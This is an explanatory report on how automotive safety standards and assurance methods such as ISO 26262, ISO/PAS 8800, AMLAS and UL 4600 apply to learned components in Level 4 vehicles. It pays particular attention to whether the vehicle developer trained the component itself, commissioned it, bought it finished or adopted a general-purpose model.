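# Applying safety engineering practices to learned components in Level 4 automated vehicles

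## Level 4 vehicles, their learned components and who trains them

A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions and, if it cannot continue, brings itself to safety without help from anyone on board. Robotaxis are the best-known kind. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

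Engineers train much of the software in a Level 4 vehicle on recorded examples instead of writing it line by line. A part whose behaviour comes from training, such as a pedestrian detector, is a learned component. The vehicle developer is the company that puts the driving system together and is responsible for the vehicle's safety. It may have trained the component itself, ordered it from a supplier or bought it ready-made. How the developer obtained the component matters for safety work, because much of what an engineer would want to know about it lies in its data and training.

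### What changes at Level 4

SAE International's engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the levels. They run from 0 to 5 and describe the roles that a design assigns to the person and the machine, regardless of what either does in practice. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road and corrects the system. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, so the person may look away but must stay ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving and also handles its own failures. At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software that do the driving make up an automated driving system (ADS).

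A Level 3 or Level 4 system drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Two of the standard's other examples show how the design changes when the ADS cannot rely on a person to take over. When a radar fails in a Level 3 car, the ADS slows down, asks the person to take over and keeps driving for several seconds in the meantime. When a computing module fails in a Level 4 car, the ADS switches to a spare and uses it to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. Depending on the failure and the road, the car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to the depot. A car that can pull over unaided on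 only some roads in its ODD is still Level 3. Remote staff may advise a Level 4 vehicle, for instance that the object ahead is an empty bag, but SAE International still counts the ADS as the driver.

Simply switching off is therefore no answer to a fault. Vyas and Xu (2024), in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish fail-safe designs, which shut a function down, from fail-operational designs, which keep it running at reduced performance, and they argue that automated vehicles have to be fail-operational. (They also write that Level 4 systems need a driver to act in some situations. By SAE's definitions that is true only of Level 3.)

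Hardware faults usually trigger an alarm, but a learned component can fail without one. When a detector misses a pedestrian, every circuit may be working and no error code appears. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road can still brake. A Level 3 user who is looking elsewhere gets no request to take over, because the system has not detected a problem. Protection against silent errors therefore weakens as soon as the person stops watching. Level 4 also removes the human backup for failures that the system does detect.

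*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) states that either the AI components must never make an error, or a monitor must detect their errors and intervene before they cause a catastrophe. The first option looks unachievable. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, says that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that the design of the whole system has to allow for that.

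Staying inside the ODD can depend on a learned component. A system designed to drive only in daylight must detect when daylight ends. The National Academies point out that if it judges the light from camera images, errors in that judgement become errors about whether the vehicle should be driving.

### A pedestrian at dusk

A robotaxi might be travelling at 40 km/h past a row of parked vans shortly after sunset when a person in a dark coat steps out from between two of them.

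Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw measurements many times a second. Sensing relies mostly on physics and conventional signal processing. Camera images have little contrast in low light, while lidar supplies its own light.

Detection software turns the measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. This step is nearly always learned. Tracking then links the detections over time to obtain each object's speed and direction, using learned or conventional methods. Prediction estimates where the person will be over the next few seconds. Learned models are widely used for this too, and they typically give several possible futures, such as the person walking on, stopping or stepping back.

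Planning selects a path and a speed. Developers mix hand-written rules, mathematical optimisation and, increasingly, learned planners. Planning must account for possible hazards as well as detected objects. Ullrich and colleagues describe a street beside a school just after lessons end. The lane ahead is free, but children may appear from between the parked cars, so the legal speed may be too high. Control software, usually conventional, then turns the plan into brake pressure.

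A rough calculation shows how little room the car has. At 40 km/h it covers 11.1 metres a second. If the brakes engage half a second after the first usable measurement and then slow the car at 6 m/s², it travels 5.6 metres before braking and 11.1²/(2 × 6), or 10.3 metres, while braking, about 16 metres in all. A detector that runs at ten frames a second and recognises the dark coat three frames late adds another 3.3 metres.

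Dividing the work into modules with fixed interfaces lets engineers check and replace each module separately. After a near miss with a pedestrian, they can check the log to see whether the pedestrian was missing from the object list or was listed with a bad prediction. Ullrich and colleagues add that this advantage shrinks as designs let planning and prediction feed back into each other.

A single network can do the whole task instead. The British company Wayve trains one model this way, and Tesla replaced its modular code with a similar "end-to-end" design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the modular version had been much easier to debug but that human values had proved very difficult to write into code. Waymo (2026) objects that nobody can fully follow how a network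 that maps pixels straight to steering commands reaches its decisions, and it adds an independent check to its own learned system. Waymo competes with both companies, so it has an interest in the argument, but the engineering difficulty is real. Without an intermediate list of objects, an engineer cannot readily tell whether late braking began with an error in detection, prediction or planning.

Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is an intermediate design. It takes video from up to seven cameras and produces a planned path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It can also output short decisions such as "yield" or "stop", which NVIDIA suggests a separate planner can use.

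### How training works

Training a pedestrian detector goes through seven steps, and at each of them somebody makes choices that bear on the scene at dusk.

Engineers collect recordings and select training data from them. They choose which cities, hours and weather to record, which sensors to use and where to mount them, and how much simulated data to add for events too rare or dangerous to record. A fleet that stops recording at four o'clock in winter will capture few pedestrians at dusk. The National Academies explain that gaps of this kind lead to wrong decisions, and training also tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones.

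To label training images, a person draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. Missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong classes all damage performance. Written instructions have to settle doubtful cases, such as how much of a half-hidden person must be visible to need a box, or whether somebody pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) mentions a 2018 accident in which a vehicle on a test drive killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Prediction models need less labeling because the recording itself shows what a person did next.

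The **loss** is a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the label. A common one for classification is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A pedestrian recognised with p = 0.9 contributes a loss of 0.11, and one recognised with p = 0.1 contributes 2.30. If engineers multiply the loss for missed pedestrians by, say, five, the network tends to miss fewer of them, but false alarms, such as braking for a shadow, tend to become more frequent. Engineers who set this multiplier in the training script are therefore making a safety decision.

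The weights are the numbers inside the network, often millions or billions of them, that determine its output. Training changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the loss L, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the step size, and repeats this many times over the data. Engineers choose the network's structure, the step size, the length of training and the starting point. They often start with a network that somebody else has trained for general purposes and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) warns that fine-tuning changes the weights and so makes any earlier proof or validation of the starting network obsolete.

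For validation, engineers keep part of the data out of training and use it to compare versions of the model, decide when to stop training, and set thresholds, such as the score above which the vehicle treats a shape as a pedestrian.

**Test.** A further set of data, which played no part in any of those choices, gives an estimate of how the component will perform. Someone has to choose what it contains and how to keep it separate. Splitting the data image by image is not enough, because two frames from the same drive can be almost identical. The contents also reflect an assumption about where the component may operate, and a test set without dusk scenes cannot support conclusions about performance at dusk. Planners also need another kind of test, because the other road users in a recording do not react to what the planner does. NVIDIA therefore also runs Alpamayo in a simulator that carries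 out each planned action and shows its consequences.

The trained network is often too large or too slow for the vehicle's computer, so engineers convert it to a smaller or faster form. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Super used more than 70 gigabytes of memory at its peak in a seven-camera configuration. The in-vehicle computer for which the company intends the model's smaller descendants has 64 gigabytes. Engineers shrink a network by distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", and by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. They choose the size, the precision and the conversion software. A pedestrian whose score was just above the detection threshold before conversion may fall below it afterwards, so test results from the original network do not show how the converted one will behave.

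### Four positions a vehicle developer can be in

With an **own component**, the vehicle developer makes all of these choices. Waymo is the clearest current example. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how it trains large teacher models and distils them into the smaller student models that run in its cars.

A **commissioned component** is one that a supplier trains to the vehicle developer's requirements. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the ride-hailing company Bolt plans to run at least 25,000 Lucid vehicles in Europe on NVIDIA's driving software. If regulators agree, cars without riders will collect data in Madrid from 2027, and Bolt and NVIDIA will use it to develop and validate the software for European driving. The software is only partly commissioned, since it existed before Bolt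 chose it. The contracts also have to settle whether Bolt, Lucid or NVIDIA is the vehicle developer. Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA extended a comparable partnership in October 2026. Zurvas (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* that Mercedes-Benz contributes engineering, safety expertise and its operating system, and NVIDIA contributes computing and AI.

The buyer of a **finished component** has no say over its data or training. Clear examples are hard to find among whole driving systems. The nearest is probably Lucid's Gravity robotaxi for Uber in the United States, which, Lambert notes, runs Nuro's software. It fits only to the extent that Lucid and Uber have no influence on how Nuro trains that software. A camera with a detector sealed inside is a better example.

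A **general-purpose model** is a large model that another company trained for many uses and that the developer then builds into a vehicle. Alpamayo 2 Super is one, although it already specialises in driving, because developers can use it to plan, label data, answer questions about a scene or teach smaller models. NVIDIA built Alpamayo 2 Super on Cosmos, its broader model, and trained it on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video. That video is private, and the 1,700 hours that NVIDIA publishes are a separate collection. The weights are open, and since August 2026 NVIDIA has offered them under a licence that allows fine-tuning and commercial use. The company expects the first production vehicles with distilled versions around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

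| Position | Training data | Training procedure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own component | Vehicle developer | Vehicle developer | Vehicle developer |
| Commissioned component | Supplier, developer or both, as the contract provides | Supplier, to the developer's requirements | Supplier; the developer has them if the contract says so |
| Finished component | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier; the developer receives a working product |
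| General-purpose model | Original trainer; the developer holds only what it adds | Original trainer; the developer controls only fine-tuning and distillation | Original trainer; the developer also has them if they are open |

The positions apply to individual components rather than to companies. NVIDIA supplies open models and also sells the Alpamayo Stack, which it describes as in-vehicle AI combined with independent safeguards. A carmaker that installed the stack unchanged would have a finished component. One vehicle can easily contain components in all four positions.

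### Functional safety, SOTIF and the safety case

Functional safety is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electronics and software, and ISO 26262 is the standard for it. In the scene at dusk, a camera cable might work loose, or a memory error might corrupt the detector's weights, just as the person steps out. Engineers start from the hazard, here a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. They assess how likely and how severe it is, set safety requirements, design measures to meet them and verify that the measures work. A measure might be a second camera with an overlapping view, memory that corrects its own errors, or a separate computer that can stop the car. A loose cable is the same problem whoever trained the network, so a developer in any of the four positions can do much of this work.

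Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, concerns the risk from a design that performs too poorly even when nothing is broken. For example, a detector running on working hardware may miss a person in a dark coat because it gives them a score of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. A second copy of the detector would not help, because it would make the same mistake on the same input. Engineers could retrain the detector with more recordings from dusk if they control its training. Without access to the training data, they could still rely more on lidar, restrict the ODD to daylight, or have the car slow down whenever it cannot identify an object ahead, a response that the National Academies recommend under uncertainty. These three measures would require more equipment, shorten service hours and reduce speed, respectively.

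A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN rules for driverless systems adopted on 24 June 2026 rely on a safety case, and that manufacturers have to make the demonstration. For the robotaxi, one claim might be that it stops for a pedestrian who steps out at dusk at least 16 metres ahead. That claim depends on narrower ones: the sensors register a person in dark clothing at that distance, the detector recognises the person within a set number of frames, the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration, and a failed camera leads to a minimal risk condition. Engineers can check the last two by measuring the brakes and unplugging a camera. The claim about the detector needs test results and reasons to trust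 them, such as records of what the training data contained, how people labelled it and whether the test images stayed out of training. Waymo can look for those records in its own files, while a company that buys a finished component has to support the same claim with its own tests and whatever the supplier agrees to share.

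## Where the safety practices are published and what each document asks for

Most of the published advice for a developer writing such a safety case is in eight documents: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600, the University of York's AMLAS method and two reports by SAE International. All are voluntary, but a carmaker can make one binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. A company that claims conformity with a document must meet every requirement it states with "shall".

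### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Both standards start from the vehicle and its functions, and their ratings influence how much scrutiny a learned component gets. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in that situation) and controllability (how well the people involved can avert harm). These three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A, the least demanding, to D. Events below A get the label QM (quality management) and add no special safety requirements.

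An error by a learned component can be rated QM and still need further safety assessment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) gives the example of a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software may mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway and offer the feature there. The team rated this event 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability, which gives QM. ISO 21448 has no such cut-off. Because severity and controllability are both above zero, engineers still have to assess the remaining risk, which a team that stopped at QM would not do.

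A Level 4 vehicle has no driver to avert harm, so controllability will usually get the worst rating, 3. Changing only that rating puts the same event at level A. Milder or rarer events can still be rated QM, so the warning applies to robotaxis too.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give little guidance on the internals of a learned component. Under ISO 26262, engineers check software against a detailed specification, but a pedestrian detector is specified mainly by examples. ISO 21448 covers machine learning in part of an annex.

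### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is guidance that ISO publishes before agreeing on a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, whether the AI performs a function or acts as a safety mechanism for something else.

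ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to address faults and extends ISO 21448 to address poor performance. It applies both to the "AI system", roughly the trained network and the processing directly around it. An annex reviews the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Some products need fewer documents. For example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a learned estimator of battery charge, because the estimator has no complex sensors. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient by itself for some AI techniques.

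ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard analysis from its scope because ISO treats it as vehicle-level work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this division. It argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that this has not been done for Level 3 systems. It is unlikely to be easier for Level 4. When a supplier trains the component, the vehicle developer has to set these error rates, because the supplier does not know which errors the rest of the vehicle can compensate for.

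ISO also does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because it considers the uses of AI too varied and the technology too fast-changing. Each project has to build its own assurance argument, the part of the safety case that concerns the AI system. The team starts this argument early and adds evidence throughout the lifecycle.

**Requirements.** The team takes the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis has assigned to the AI system and describes the system's input space, which covers the outside conditions it will meet and the technical properties of its data, such as image resolution. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists what ISO/PAS 8800 then requires. Each refined requirement must trace back to an assigned requirement, an assumption,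 a critical scenario or a possible cause of poor performance. If the AI system meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the team must report that to the engineers responsible for the wider system. For example, if they learn that the detector falls short below a certain light level, those engineers could slow the car or end service earlier in the evening.

Abbaspour and colleagues derive sample requirements for a component that judges whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. The component must be right at least 99% of the time, make at most one false classification in ten hours, and produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If it also classifies five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% target would allow 1,800 of those to be wrong, so it adds nothing to the limit of one. The researchers' fallback includes an alert asking the driver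 to take over, which a Level 4 design would have to replace with a minimal risk condition.

**Choice of technology.** ISO requires the team to explain why the chosen kind of model can meet the requirements, select measures in the architecture and development process, and argue that these measures work. The team also has to compare the development computer with the one in the vehicle and evaluate how the differences affect safety. Hawkins reports that, in the same part of the lifecycle, AI models "shall be trained using the training dataset" and evaluated on the validation dataset. A team can therefore apply this clause only if it trains the model or directs whoever does.

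**Data.** ISO asks for a dataset lifecycle that runs from gathering and creation through verification and validation to maintenance. The team must analyse each dataset for insufficiencies that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, find their causes and specify countermeasures. It must also link the dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements. For the pedestrian detector, a requirement about low light would lead to a requirement for recordings at dusk. An assessor should be able to follow that link in either direction, but only someone with the data, or with good records of it, can show the link.

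**Verification and validation.** Verification checks the AI system against its refined requirements, and validation checks that, after integration into the larger system, it also meets the requirements assigned to it from outside. ISO asks for tests of the integrated AI system and, where possible, of individual components, with a pass or fail criterion for every test case. The methods for deriving test cases come from ISO 26262 and include testing at boundary values. A buyer can do much of this work without seeing the training data.

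**Safety analysis.** Engineers look for faults and errors that could violate a safety requirement, trace their causes and choose countermeasures. Abbaspour and colleagues list familiar techniques for this, such as fault trees. The buyer of a sealed detector can analyse how missing a pedestrian affects the rest of the vehicle, but needs the supplier to trace the miss to a gap in the dataset.

**Operation.** After release, the company monitors the AI system, collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument. It must have a way to respond to unacceptable risks and must re-approve any modified AI system before redeploying it. The clause also covers retraining, which again requires access to the model and usually to data.

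The last clause covers confidence in training frameworks and other software tools. ISO gives no specific guidance on tools that themselves use AI, and it excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle. On a plain reading, this exclusion applies to a large teacher model that never runs in the car, even though its errors can pass to the student model that does. ISO does allow companies to use the document as a reference for such elements where no guidance exists for them.

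The process can accommodate existing networks and data. Hawkins's example, a stop-sign detector, starts from a network trained for a truck and images taken on German roads, but the team has the images, removes unsuitable ones, retrains the network and logs its decisions. The process therefore suits a component developed in-house, or one commissioned from a supplier that does the same work and shares the results. It suits finished components and general-purpose models poorly.

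The 2024 edition of ISO PAS 8800 is still in force, but ISO is working on its replacement. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, later dropped a plan to reissue it as a two-part PAS, and on 7 October 2026 registered two parts of a full International Standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain the lifecycle and general requirements for any kind of AI, with room for later parts on specific methods such as machine learning. Work on two companion reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists both as ISO projects. A contract signed now should name the 2024 edition, since clause numbers and requirements may change.

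### AMLAS

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, for safety engineers, machine-learning developers and others who need assurance about a component. It is guidance only, although it too uses "shall" for its required elements. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an updated account.

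The BSI guide resembles ISO/PAS 8800, but the two were not developed independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Hawkins worked on both the BSI guide and AMLAS, and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this area. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

AMLAS has six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for one part of the safety case. The template is a diagram that connects claims to the evidence for them. The team can return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem in a later one.

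1. **Scoping.** The team works out which of the system's safety requirements fall to the component. One example from Hawkins and colleagues is that, 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. If another component provides a backup, the requirement can be less strict. The stage produces a list of allocated safety requirements.
2. **Machine-learning requirements.** The team translates that list into terms that suit a network's output. In the example, no box drawn around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. The products are requirements for performance and robustness, and the results of validating them through expert review or simulation.
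3. **Data management.** This stage produces data requirements with a justification, a log of how the team generated the data, validation results and three datasets. Developers use one dataset to build the model and another to choose between candidates. The third is for verification.
4. **Model learning.** The products are the model, the internal test results and a development log that gives the reasons for each design decision.
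5. **Verification.** The chosen model faces data that played no part in its development and that deliberately contains many difficult cases. The team records the results and justifies its choice of verification data.
6. **Deployment.** The team logs its assumptions about the vehicle's hardware, sensors and operating conditions, checks the hardware and software against them, and writes and carries out an integration test plan. If conversion has reduced the precision of the weights, the team repeats the verification on the vehicle's own hardware. The deployment argument also covers monitoring in operation.

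A vehicle developer can lead the scoping and deployment work regardless of who trained the component, and can set the machine-learning requirements if it knows enough about the component's output. It can also verify the model on its own recordings, provided none of them were in the supplier's training set. Without access to the data and the training process, however, it must rely on what the supplier provides for the data management and model learning parts of the safety case.

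Paterson and colleagues cite applications to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, a wildfire alert system and an adviser for treating sepsis. These show that teams can carry out the process and that its early stages force safety engineers and machine-learning developers to talk to each other, but not that the resulting systems cause fewer accidents. The York team lists basic questions as open, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of the data from a safety perspective. AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning before deployment. The York team had conventional networks in mind more than large generative models, so AMLAS suits a pedestrian detector better than a model like Alpamayo.

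### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

Both documents cover the whole vehicle, so they best suit the company responsible for the finished product. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) recommends them as complementary frameworks, on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5.

UL, a US safety standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020 and the second in March 2022. The current third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, which fits Level 4 well. UL lists the subjects that the safety case must address and leaves the technical solution to the developer.

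The scope text that GlobalSpec reproduces is broad. UL includes, for example, a situation in which several injured people at the exits of a building call robotaxis to take them to medical care. A developer who wants to rely on a more orderly environment has to say so in the safety case. The text also covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including machine-learning training data specifically. Even a company that bought its detector ready-made has to discuss those effects.

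ISO published ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, in April 2025. It is a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It provides guidance on design, verification, validation and the period after release for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, trucks and buses. It includes sections on managing changes during operation, on maintenance and on handling crashes. An informative annex of about 17 pages applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving and so adopts that document's assumptions about data and training.

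According to BSI's summary of the scope, the document does not apply to any ADS, or related element, that was in operation or under development before publication. This probably exempts most robotaxis now carrying passengers. Developers of older systems can still follow the guidance, and customers may insist on it, but an older system's failure to follow it is not in itself a departure from the document. ISO registered a revision in December 2025, eight months after the first edition.

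### SAE J3321 and J3329

SAE International published *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (J3321) in March 2026. This information report has no mandatory requirements and covers only verification and validation during development, but it includes AI outside the vehicle and AI tools used to build the product, such as automated labelling, data-quality checks and generative models that write test scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on such tools, so J3321 is more useful for finding ways to check a network that a supplier uses to label another network's training images. The people who run the labelling tool are best placed to check it, and for a bought component they work for the supplier.

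SAE International published J3329, *Artificial Intelligence in Ground Vehicles*, in April 2026. It describes technical, operational and regulatory challenges and refers readers to published standards that address them, so a developer can use it as an index to those standards.

*Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Safety Standards* (Burton, 2024) may be an easier starting point for suppliers new to the car industry. This 32-page SAE research report interprets the standards from the perspective of a company developing a learned perception function. It came out four months before the published version of ISO/PAS 8800.

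### Where the documents assume access to data or training

In the table, "covered" means that the document gives requirements or guidance for that stage. "Access" means that the work also assumes access to the training data or training procedure, directly or through the supplier. A dash marks a stage outside the document's scope.

| Document | Hazard analysis | Requirements | Data, design and training | Testing | Operation |
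|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Left to vehicle-level standards | Covered | Access | Covered | Access, for retraining |
| AMLAS | Needed as an input | Covered | Access | Covered | Covered |
| UL 4600 | Covered | Covered | Access | Covered | Covered |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Covered | Covered | Access, through its AI annex | Covered | Covered |
| SAE J3321 | — | — | Access, for checking tools | Covered | — |
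| SAE J3329 | No tasks | No tasks | No tasks | No tasks | No tasks |

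## How to decide whether a practice can be applied

Many of the practices in these documents are meant for whoever trained the network, not for a developer who bought a pedestrian detector. Five questions help engineers decide which practices they can apply. Engineers should ask them about one practice and one component at a time, because a company may be able to carry out a practice on a network it trained but not on a sealed camera in the same vehicle.

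1. Does the practice assume something that a learned component lacks, such as a complete specification or readable code? A rule about naming variables does. Counting how often the component misses a pedestrian does not.
2. What access does the practice need: the training data, the training procedure, the weights, the outputs, or only the vehicle? Correcting wrong labels takes the data, and penalising missed pedestrians more heavily takes the training procedure. Breaking connections inside the network to see how it fails takes the weights. Counting missed pedestrians takes the outputs, and measuring the stopping distance takes only the vehicle.
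3. If the developer lacks that access, can another party do the work and hand over evidence that the developer can check? A letter stating that the supplier reviewed its labels leaves little to check. A random sample of labelled images with the reviewers' corrections is much better.
4. Does the result bear on a hazard in this vehicle's ODD? Tests on snow-covered roads add nothing to the safety case of a robotaxi in a city where it never snows.
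5. Has anyone shown that the practice works on components of this size? A method that proves properties of a network with a few hundred neurons may never finish on one with millions.

If the practice works for the component, the developer applies it, or has another party do the work and checks the evidence. If it does not work, or neither option is possible, the developer looks for another practice with the same purpose. If there is none, the developer has to either narrow the ODD until the safety case no longer needs the missing evidence, for instance by ending service at sunset, or reject the component.

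A practice that only addresses conditions outside the ODD, like the snow tests, needs no replacement, but the developer still has to explain the omission. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) points out that a project under the standard must supply every required work product or argue why it is unnecessary.

Three of the questions have published sources. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked which of the standard's software techniques suit a learned component at all. The question about hazards follows ordinary ISO 26262 practice, where software safety requirements cover only functions whose failure could violate a higher safety requirement. The question about proof responds to Radlak and colleagues' criticism that the Salay analysis does not cover how effective the techniques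 are. It mentions size because *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) says that complete testing and verification is infeasible for images and video, but that simple models working on a few sensor values avoid this problem. The questions about access and about work by another party, the order of the questions, and the list of outcomes are inferences from the four positions a developer can be in.

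### The first sorting of ISO 26262's software methods

Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. Of these, 34 apply to software units, the smallest separately tested pieces of a program. The researchers assumed that machine learning would appear only inside single units and that ordinary code would connect those units.

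They sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups. Engineers can use the "OK" techniques unchanged. Most of these are black-box techniques, such as testing at boundary values, which don't depend on how the component works inside. Fault injection is also in this group, because engineers can break links in a network or change its weights at random. The "Adapt" group includes the walk-through, in which people read through the code together, because nobody can read a neural network that way without some added means of explanation. The "N/A" techniques, such as the rule against using one variable name for several things, make sense only for code.

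About 40% of the unit-level techniques (13 or 14) ended up in the last group. The share was similar whether the Waterloo team counted all techniques or only the recommended ones. Mohseni and colleagues later quoted the 40% as a figure for software safety methods in general. That overstates the share, because the other 41 techniques concern the architecture, for which the Waterloo team had assumed ordinary programming. However, the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong mostly to the lower integrity levels, where the risk is smaller.

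A simple count of methods gives a rule about pointers the same weight as a whole type of test. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, refined the count by going through every requirement in Part 6 of ISO 26262. Their list has 83 methods, eight more than the simple count, which matches the eight coding guidelines it includes. They traced the difficulties to two obstacles: nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like or tell from a neural network's weights how it reaches a decision.

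To measure the effect of each obstacle, they calculated the weighted share of methods that remain usable:

S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a)

R(m,a) is 1 if ISO recommends method m at integrity level a and 2 if it highly recommends it. C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. The scores were then averaged over the four integrity levels.

| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
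|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Both obstacles apply to a neural pedestrian detector, a case the pair did not score. But a method that fails under one obstacle will also fail under both, so the scores for this case cannot exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

The 0.97 indicates that a company that buys a sealed component can test it almost as well as if it could see inside, provided its engineers have something to test against. Salay and Czarnecki therefore recommend partial specifications, statements that must hold for every input even though they do not fully define the right answer. For example, an object more than eight feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian, and a pedestrian is still a pedestrian if the image shifts one pixel to the right or if it is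 snowing. Anyone who can feed images to a detector can test its outputs against such statements, and a monitor can check some of them on the road, but only the party that trains the network can build them into the loss function.

### New requirements for training

Where Part 6 had nothing suitable, Salay and Czarnecki wrote twelve new requirements. One, applied at the start of the project, requires the team to use ordinary programming if it can acceptably meet a safety requirement. In their example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" needs machine learning, but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" does not, because lidar or radar with conventional signal processing is enough. Similarly, a developer who cannot get enough information about a pedestrian detector to support the braking claim may be able to base that claim on a programmed obstacle detector instead.

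Two of the requirements deal with the training procedure. First, the team must analyse whether it has controlled the differences between training and operation, such as a different camera angle, and whether it has allowed for slow changes in the surroundings. This analysis also covers how the loss represents safety and what the team has done to keep the network from memorising details specific to the training set. Second, the team must build the partial specifications into training as far as possible.

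The others cover collecting and checking the data, measuring its uncertainty, splitting it into training, validation and test sets, choosing and tuning the model, showing that the features it relies on are causally related to its output, and finding out why a test passed or failed. Nine of the twelve concern data, choice of model, training or tuning, so they are the job of whoever trains the component. Salay and Czarnecki did not discuss what a buyer should do about them. The buyer can still apply the gate and can investigate test results, since some explanation techniques need only a model's inputs and outputs.

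They also concluded from ISO's existing text on unit testing that each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, because programmers can remove every software error they know about. If a detector misses 1% of 50,000 test pedestrians, engineers have 500 cases to examine.

Later standards contain counterparts to much of this, although the resemblance does not prove that these came from Waterloo. The closest are the ISO/PAS 8800 clauses on datasets, the input space and the choice of model. The ISO/PAS 8800 requirement to justify the model is weaker than the Waterloo requirement, because a team can meet it without showing that ordinary programming would fail.

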